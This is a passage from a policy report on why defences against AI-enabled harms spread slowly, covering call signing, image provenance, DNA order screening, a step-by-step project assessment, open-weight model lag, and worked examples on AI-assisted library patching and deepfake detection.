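When the FTC released the 2025 figures, it emphasised that complaints were still about 48% below 2021. But robocall complaints rose by 46% in 2025. Complaint numbers also depend on how people behave, since those who have stopped answering unknown numbers, or no longer expect the authorities to help, don't report anything.

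Estimates of the calls themselves look less encouraging. YouMail's *U.S. Robocalls Continue Upward Trend as Consumers Received More Than 4.3 Billion* (2026) estimates that there were 4.35 billion robocalls in July 2026, about the same as a year earlier. About half were probably wanted, such as appointment reminders. The previous 12 months had 48.7 billion robocalls, the lowest 12-month total since September 2022. YouMail sells its users protection from such calls and extrapolates from the calls they receive, so its figures are rough.

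Even if the calls had fallen by half, signing might not have been the cause. Phone companies also began to block more calls, and the FCC now requires them to trace illegal ones and to file plans for preventing them. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade associations, argue that signing is meant to tell the receiving company who originated a call and whether the caller may use the number. By that standard, signing could succeed without reducing unwanted calls, because a scammer can call from a number he has legally rented.

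### Provenance data for images and video

Provenance data protects a viewer only if a device or program writes it, the platforms keep it, and the viewer's software shows it. Camera makers adopted it first. Leica and Nikon began adding support in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). These makers sell to press photographers, who have a professional reason to prove their pictures are genuine.

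Phones matter more because they take most of the world's pictures. Google now attaches provenance data to every JPEG photograph from its Pixel camera app, even when the phone is offline. Google Photos keeps the data when someone edits a picture that already has it, and displays it in the image's details panel. The owner doesn't have to decide anything, which removes the hardest part of adoption, but a viewer still has to open the panel to see the data.

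Much of this provenance data is still lost when people upload their pictures. PetaPixel spent two weeks in 2025 testing a browser extension that checks it and found the extension mostly useless, because so few of the pictures encountered had any.

Suppose 30% of new photographs come from devices that write provenance data, platforms keep the data on 20% of those, and viewers' software shows it for half of the photographs that still have it. Only 3% of new photographs then reach viewers with a visible record. Platforms are the limiting step in this invented example, because doubling the number of devices would raise the share to 6%, while persuading every platform to keep the data would raise it to 15%.

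TikTok joined the steering committee of the standard's governing body in July 2026, according to C2PA (2026), but this doesn't show how many videos keep their data. In February, C2PA (2026) claimed that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of the standard. That figure counts organisations, which might each sign everything they publish or only one advertisement. Estimating coverage would require a random sample of the pictures people see online.

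Platforms have little commercial reason to adopt the provenance standard quickly, since they would pay for the engineering and most users don't choose a social network for its records of where pictures came from. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* (2026), by the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, describes progress as slow and frustrating but calls 2025 a turning point. Law could supply an incentive. A Californian statute passed in 2025 requires large platforms to disclose provenance data from January 2027, and makers of cameras and phones to offer it in new devices from January 2028.

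There is no measured effect on deception yet, and forgers can simply leave their files unsigned.

### Screening of DNA orders

Screening of DNA orders began as a voluntary measure. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to check both the customer and the sequence ordered. The consortium has long said that its members account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity for making genes. The other 20% of capacity could belong to many small firms.

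Members don't necessarily catch everything either. In a test published in 2024, researchers linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. A supplier can therefore take part in screening and still fail to stop a worrying order, although updated screening software has done well in a controlled test. The 2024 result doesn't show how many suppliers would have sold to a buyer without scientific credentials.

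Suppliers of synthetic DNA pay to screen orders, but the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have caught a disease made with their products. Screening protects a supplier's reputation, but it also raises costs and slows deliveries, which gives an advantage to rivals that don't screen. Conditions on government funding could change this. Under an American framework issued in 2024, researchers with federal grants would have had to buy from suppliers that screened, starting in spring 2025. Suppliers that refused would have lost some of their best customers. Shops faced similar financial pressure to adopt chip terminals when those without them became liable for fraud.

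In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They missed the deadline and still hadn't published a new version by the end of 2025. British guidance from 2024 was voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, but suppliers don't have to follow them until they become law.

Rules for suppliers also don't cover laboratories that make DNA on their own machines. As more laboratories buy these machines, screening by suppliers could cover a smaller share of synthetic DNA, even if every supplier takes part. Manufacturers could build screening into new machines, but existing ones may stay in use for years without it.

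The best available measures of how well screening works are the share of suppliers that take part and the share of test orders they stop. Too few attempted attacks are known to estimate how many screening has prevented.

### What helped and what got in the way

The cases differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| Fix | Who had to act | Private reason to act | Works alongside older systems? | Main way round it |
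|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date repair | Owners of computer systems | Strong, because their own systems would fail | Yes | None |
| Chip cards | Banks and shops | Strong for shops after 2015 | Yes, by keeping the stripe | Online fraud |
| Signed calls | Thousands of phone companies | Weak, and some profit from illegal calls | No, older networks remove the signature | Old networks and careless carriers |
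| Provenance data | Makers of devices and software, and platforms | Weak for most platforms | Partly, since files still open but may lose the data | Unsigned files |
| DNA screening | Suppliers and makers of DNA machines | Some, mainly reputation | Yes | Suppliers that don't screen, and machines in laboratories |

Five cases can suggest causes but can't prove them. These five are unusually well documented, while a fix that nobody adopted may leave almost no records. Several advantages also coincided in the date repair, so we can't tell from its success which ones mattered. A fairer test would start with a list of fixes compiled before the results were known, such as every security standard published in one year, and follow all of them.

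How quickly a fix spreads may depend less on how many organisations have to act than on whether inaction would hurt them. A huge number of owners made the date repair in time. They didn't need to agree with each other, and each would have suffered from its own neglect. Illegal calls are the opposite case, because a few dozen carriers handle most of them but make money by doing so. The number matters more when no organisation has a strong reason to act, because a regulator can put pressure on five large platforms more easily than on thousands of small firms.

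Chip cards show that outsiders can give businesses a reason of their own to adopt a fix. The 2015 change in liability gave them a reason to use technology that already worked. Card networks could impose that change because shops wanted to keep accepting their cards. Phone companies have no equally powerful customer who can refuse to deal with the careless ones, so the FCC proposes to make carriers check the companies whose calls they accept.

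A fix that works with old equipment can spread gradually, because its first users don't have to wait for everyone else. But the old weakness remains for as long as the old equipment is in use, as it did with the magnetic stripe. A sensible compromise is to allow the old method at first and announce a date when it will stop working.

Good measurements probably helped chip cards spread too, because a bank could see its counterfeit losses fall and a shop could estimate what a terminal would save. A test beforehand can also persuade people to adopt a fix, even if they won't see the benefit afterwards. An engineer in 1998 could set a computer's clock forward to 2000 and watch the payroll program fail. A hospital can similarly disconnect its AI service for a day, but a platform has no comparable test to show its managers what will happen if it ignores provenance data.

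Displacement, in which criminals switch to another route, matters most once a fix is widespread. The fix can still be worthwhile, because the new route may be harder or less profitable. If a fix prevents $100 million of fraud but criminals recover $60 million by another route, society is $40 million better off before paying for the fix, so the fix is worth buying only if it costs less than that. Working out the net benefit requires measuring fraud by the other route as well, starting before the fix is in place.

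## Assessing a defensive research project step by step

A team planning a new defence usually has no field data on it, but can still check the plan for a weakness that would make the finished tool useless. The procedure below combines published parts in a new way, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Name one causal path from AI to a harm.
2. Find the limiting step, the slowest stage between the idea for a fix and its protective effect.
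3. Score the plan on the three Sarewitz-Nelson rules (cause and effect, testability, technical core).
4. Ask how an attacker would respond.
5. Name the people who must adopt the fix, and say why they would.
6. Compare the time the fix needs with the time available.
7. Check whether the tool also helps attackers.
8. Run the cheapest test that could end the project.

Step 1 uses Bernardi and colleagues' chain of use, initial harm and impact. For step 3, Almudi and colleagues would ask users as well as experts for scores, since users also know what a technology can do. Step 8 is last because the earlier steps show what to test, but a team should run that test before it builds anything substantial.

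### Questions and readiness levels from engineering

DARPA, the agency behind the AI Cyber Challenge, asks eight questions about every proposed research programme. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, wrote them. The *Heilmeier Catechism* requires proposers to explain without jargon what they are trying to do, how people do it today, and what is new in their approach. They also have to say who would care if it worked, what the risks are, how much money and time they need, and which mid-term and final "exams" would show success.

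The ban on jargon is a good check on step 1. "We will stop a malicious email attachment from taking over a hospital's mail server" identifies which harm would shrink, unlike "We will strengthen resilience to AI-enabled threats."

None of the eight questions directly covers who will install the result or how an opponent will react. ARPA-H (2024), the American agency for ambitious health research, uses the same eight and adds two. One is how the programme will deal with cost, accessibility and ease of use so that everyone can benefit. The other is how people might misunderstand or misuse it.

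Technology readiness levels measure only how far an invention has been developed. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* lists nine. At level 3, software is a limited version that tests whether the critical parts could work. At level 5, the whole program runs with existing systems, or simulations of them, in conditions like those it is meant for. At level 7, a prototype with all its key functions works in the real setting. At level 9, people have used the finished product successfully and someone maintains it.

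GAO, the US government's auditor, has some evidence that committing to a product too early is expensive. Its *TRA Guide* compares four products. The Comanche helicopter entered development with its main technologies at readiness levels 3 to 5, and its costs doubled. A satellite whose solar cells were at level 6 and a car whose new features were at level 8 had no overruns or delays. Four products is a very small sample, though, and GAO says that changes to Comanche's scope and funding also raised its costs. According to GAO's *Best Practices*, the Air Force Research Laboratory accepts level 6 as enough to launch a weapons programme. A research funder has to start at a lower level, but it can refuse to pay for distributing a tool that has only worked in a laboratory.

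The levels need careful interpretation when there is an attacker. A phishing filter could be at level 9 and still protect almost nobody because few companies have bought it. Its level can also fall if criminals start writing a new kind of message. Experts told GAO that even without an opponent, an assessment stays valid for only one to six months. A level also doesn't show how hard the next one will be to reach, so some engineers use a separate five-point scale of difficulty.

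### Estimating how much harm a project would remove

Once a team has named a path, it can make a rough estimate from five numbers. The figures here are invented.

| Factor | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the research succeeds | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Share of the harm that comes by this path | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Effectiveness where the tool is in use | 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Coverage | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
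| Share of prevented harm not displaced to another route | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Harm removed (all five multiplied) | 3.4% | 0.2% to 17% |

If coverage doubles to 0.6, the project removes 6.7% of the harm. If engineers instead make the tool perfect, effectiveness rises from 0.8 to 1 and the project removes 4.2%, only a quarter more than before. The team would therefore do better to spend its next month finding users than improving the tool, unless people are refusing it because it isn't good enough.

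This comparison is more reliable than the 3.4% estimate. Doubling coverage doubles the result whatever the other four numbers are, so errors in them don't affect the comparison, though they can change the total a lot. The project removes 0.2% of the harm if every factor is at the bottom of its range and 17% if every factor is at the top, about 80 times as much.

Those extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent. If each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, about eight in ten results would lie between 1.3% and 6%. But one hopeful person usually supplies all five guesses. If each guess is 20% too high, the product is about two and a half times what it should be. GAO warns that optimism is common in development programmes, partly because managers need to promise good performance to get funding.

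The number of factors also affects the answer. A sceptic could split "the research succeeds" into four stages with a 0.8 chance each, which would lower the estimated chance of success to 0.41 without any new evidence. An advocate can raise the estimate by leaving a stage out.

The factors can also depend on each other. Low coverage, for instance, leaves attackers more unprotected targets to move to, which lowers the share not displaced. The 3.4% is an average of two outcomes. The project removes 6.7% if the research succeeds and nothing if it fails.

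The table has no factor for harm caused by the tool itself. This hardly matters for an air filter, but it does for a deepfake detector, which can label a genuine video as fake.

### How much time there is

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability. This is the time available for building a defence.

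Toner's argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A policy with a frontier target applies to whichever models are currently the most advanced, which only a few companies can afford to train. A policy with a fixed-capability target tries to keep one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, from people who would misuse it. Because an ability gets cheaper to match over time, Toner concludes that restrictions can delay access to a dangerous ability but can't prevent it indefinitely, and that defenders should use the delay.

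She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases of new capabilities, or researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier so that defenders start sooner. She also admits that the buffer may be too short. There would be no buffer if a new technique made models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking.

The lag between closed and open-weight models roughly measures the buffer, because a developer can't recall a model after releasing its parameters (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Their paper, *Beyond the Binary*, cites a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models released by June 2026 and found a shorter lag of 4 months on narrow hacking tasks and nearly 7 on long simulated attacks, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. The simulated networks had no active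 defenders, so the test compares the models with each other but doesn't show how well they would do against a guarded company.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, places GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, six to seven months behind the best closed models. But on one test of attacks on Chrome, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times in 410, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced four months earlier, succeeded 56 times, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, ran that comparison. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test in which two open-weight models matched or beat five closed ones, none of them from Anthropic, at finding planted flaws in web applications, so open-weight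 models may not lag on some tasks.

Across all abilities, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. The true figure could be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A downloadable model may also be too big for most people to run. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that one leading model takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and that the best model that runs on a single graphics processor is much weaker. But criminals can rent computers, so the size of the leading models offers less protection than it seems to.

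A buffer of four to seven months is short compared with the time most fixes take. Organisations take an estimated three to five months to get from a private report of a software flaw to an installed fix, and American shops took over three years to put chip terminals in 70% of storefronts. Suppose the buffer is six months, and a new defence takes a year to develop and another four months to install. A team that starts when the capability first appears will finish ten months late. Even if the buffer is twice as long, the team will be four months late. To finish in time, it would have to start before any model has the capability, so forecasting is useful.

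Lateness matters less for a harm that continues for years than for a single irreversible event. If attacks continue at a steady rate for five years after the capability spreads, a defence that arrives ten months late misses a sixth of them. This would reduce the 3.4% in the invented estimate to 2.8%.

Software repair also involves a much shorter race, which starts when developers publish a fix that attackers can study. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox security patches, and it built working attacks from eight of them. Its first demonstration attack on Windows took 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Attackers no longer need a restricted model for this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 used fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. It built working attacks on six Firefox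 releases, for about $1,000 each.

### Tools that also help attackers

Many defensive tools are dual-use, meaning that attackers can use them too. According to *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, people argue about whether to release such tools mostly from ideology, because nobody has good evidence on whether attackers or defenders gain more. A project team can ask a narrower question about what its tool would let an attacker do that he can't do with the tools he already has.

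A program that finds flaws might help attackers very little if it only combines public models with standard techniques. It might help them a lot if the team has spent a year tuning it to one kind of hospital equipment, in which case the team should give it to the manufacturer before anyone else.

Restricting access also keeps out defenders whom the team doesn't know. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used an open-weight model to help defend itself during a break-in. The article also quotes a critic of open release, who says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. If he is right, giving both sides the same tool at the same time will often favour the gang.

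A team should check both its software and its results for the same problem. A list of unrepaired flaws is more useful to a criminal than the program used to find them. A forger can use a public detector to check whether a fake is good enough.

### Choosing the first test

A test that could end the project is worth running early even if the project will probably pass. Suppose a project would cost $2 million, and a $20,000 test has a 20% chance of showing that it can't work. The test saves $400,000 on average, twenty times what it costs. This assumes that the team would stop if the project failed, and that the test rarely rejects a project that would have worked.

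If several tests could end the project, the team should start with the one that has the lowest cost relative to its chance of ending the project. Suppose a laboratory trial costs $200,000 and has a 50% chance of ending the project, while interviews with likely users cost $10,000 and have a 30% chance. Doing the interviews first would cost $150,000 on average, because there is a 70% chance that the team would still need the trial. Doing the trial first would cost $205,000 on average. Engineers often start with the trial anyway, because it is the part they know how to do.

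Before it runs the test, the team should write down what result would make it stop the project, because a bad result is easy to explain away afterwards.

### Automated repair for a neglected library

Imagine a C library that unpacks compressed files. Hundreds of other programs use it, and one volunteer maintains it in her evenings. A team asks for $400,000 to use AI agents to find and repair the library's flaws.

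The path from attack to harm is easy to describe. A criminal emails a malicious archive to a hospital, the mail server unpacks it to check for viruses, and a memory error in the decompression library lets him take over the server. He then encrypts the hospital's files and demands money, and the hospital cancels operations.

The plan fails at the limiting step, the volunteer's review of each patch. The team could pay her for two days a week and send only patches that come with a reproducible attack and new tests. It could also start with the code that reads the beginning of each file, since every malicious archive has to pass through it.

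The plan does well on the three rules. A reasonable scorer might give it 0.7 for cause and effect, 0.8 for testability and 0.9 for its technical core. Cause and effect scores lowest because criminals can get in by other means.

An attacker may also look for another flaw in the same library, which is a reason to rewrite its most exposed part in a memory-safe language or run the library in an isolated process, where a successful attack gains little. Both take longer than fixing individual flaws.

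The maintainer has a reason to adopt good patches, since they spare her later reports. Companies that package Linux already distribute her releases to their customers. The makers of programs that contain their own copy of the library are harder to reach, because some won't know that they use it. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) suggests that organisations could use AI agents to patch other people's software themselves instead of waiting for the supplier. A large bank might manage that, but a small hospital has nobody to test the result, so the team should put most of its effort into the official release.

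The plan only partly passes the timing test. The team could set up existing tools in about three months, and the fixes would take another three to five months to reach users. Open-weight models can already find flaws like these, so there is no buffer left for today's capability. But criminals have thousands of libraries to choose from and may not have reached this one, and each repair protects people for as long as the code is in use.

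The flaw-finding software adds little to what attackers can already download. They would learn more from the patches, so the team should keep those private until release day and let the Linux packagers prepare their versions for the same day. It shouldn't hold back finished patches for long, though, because someone else may find the same flaws.

The cheapest useful test needs no new software. The team pays the maintainer to review ten AI-written patches for minor flaws. If she rejects more than half, or if reviewing each one takes her longer than writing the fix herself, the team should stop or change the project. Meanwhile, the team can look up how many users installed the library's last security release, which costs almost nothing and gives a better estimate of coverage than guessing.

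### A public deepfake detector for elections

A second team wants to build a free website where voters can upload a video and learn whether AI made it. Bernardi and colleagues list content detection among the possible defences against election manipulation. They describe a path in which someone uses AI to create misleading media, voters form false beliefs, and this leads to misrepresentation or political instability.

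This is too broad for step 1, because nobody can count the false beliefs that a detector prevented. In a narrower path, someone clones an election official's voice to falsely announce that a polling station has moved, and some people go to the wrong place and don't vote.

The limiting step is getting the result to a voter before she believes the video or passes it on. The analysis takes seconds, but a voter who suspects nothing won't visit the website, even if the detector becomes faster or more accurate.

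The original plan scores perhaps 0.3 for cause and effect, 0.4 for testability and 0.4 for its technical core. The team can test whether the detector recognises a fake, but not whether it improved the election. The technical core is weak because detectors are often much less reliable outside the laboratory.

The attackers' response is a bigger problem. A forger can upload his own fakes until one passes. If the detector catches 90% of them and each attempt is independent, he will need ten attempts on average, and an AI generator can make ten versions in minutes. Voters who check the surviving fake on the website would then read that it looks genuine. The plan therefore fails steps 4 and 7 for the same reason. Limiting uploads would slow him down, but he could use several accounts.

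The other serious problem is adoption. Voters have little reason to check videos that agree with their views. Social networks could run the detector on every video, but fakes are so rare that false alarms would far outnumber correct detections. Journalists have more reason to use it, because broadcasting a fake damages a newsroom's reputation.

The team has until election day to finish the detector. If the work takes nine months and the election is a year away, the detector could be ready. But the generators are already public, and a new one could appear in the last month, so a readiness assessment from the spring might be out of date by the autumn.

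The cheapest test, which might cost a few thousand dollars, is to run existing detectors on 200 recordings of known origin from the last election, most of them genuine, with the cut-off fixed in advance. If the best detector wrongly flags ten of the genuine recordings, a public website would do harm, because politicians could cite it to dismiss genuine recordings that embarrassed them.

#### A narrower version

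The team could work with newsrooms and election offices instead of voters. Each election office would register a phone number and a signing key before the campaign. When a newsroom receives a recording about voting, it checks the signature or calls the registered number, whatever the voice sounds like. Nobody has to recognise a fake, and a forger can't practise against the check. Editors also have a professional reason to use it. The team can test it by sending false announcements to newsrooms that have agreed to take part and counting how many broadcast them.

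The table compares all three plans, again with invented figures. For the library, the total is all the harm from its flaws. For the other two, it is all the harm from misleading recordings in the election.

| | Library repair | Public detector | Newsroom checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Share of harm on this path | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Effectiveness | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
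| Coverage | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Share not displaced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Harm removed | 7.4% | 0.13% | 1.0% |

The newsroom plan targets only a quarter as much harm as the public detector but removes about eight times as much, mainly because its coverage is higher. Nearly all of the exposure remains, including anything that spreads from voter to voter without passing through a newsroom. Its promoters could honestly claim that it protects voting instructions in the news, but not that it protects elections.

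The 7.4% isn't directly comparable with the other two results, because each is a percentage of a different total harm. If the library's flaws cause $5 million of harm a year, the repair project saves about $370,000 a year and pays for itself in just over a year. The public detector could match that at the same cost only if misleading recordings did almost 60 times as much harm, or nearly $300 million a year. Some people would say a stolen election is far worse than that, so the estimate alone doesn't rule the detector out. The stronger reason to reject it is that forgers can practice against it and it can discredit true recordings, neither of which the table includes.

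### When to stop

According to GAO, a readiness assessment should help managers decide whether to continue a technology, do more work on it or drop it, but they don't always decide quickly. The US Army was halfway through the schedule for its Future Combat Systems program and had spent $12 billion when GAO reported that 42 of the program's 44 critical technologies weren't mature. The army cancelled the program three years later.

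A small project can avoid this by agreeing on its conditions for stopping before the first payment. These would suit most defensive work:

- The people who would have to install the fix have tried it and won't commit to using it, even with help.
- Attackers in a realistic test get round the fix for less than it costs to improve it.
- The fix can't arrive until after most of the harm, and nobody can shorten the slowest stage.
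- The tool would give attackers something new, and there is no way to get it to defenders first.
- Even the hopeful end of the estimate is worth less than the money still needed.

Money already spent does not count in the last condition. If a team has spent $900,000, needs $300,000 more and could prevent at most $200,000 of harm, it should stop, even if it is close to finishing.

Failing a single rule from step 3 isn't on the list, because some inventions succeed without meeting the rules. A failed test may also point to a better project, as with the newsroom checks. But a team can always propose narrowing its project once more to keep its funding. A funder could allow one revision and then treat the next version as a new application that competes with all the others. Someone outside the team should make that decision, since GAO's standard for an objective assessment is that independent people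 do it.

Stopping also takes work. The library team may have a list of flaws it has found but not repaired, and it can't just delete the list or post it online. It should keep enough money to send the maintainer the remaining reports and answer her questions until she has dealt with the reports.
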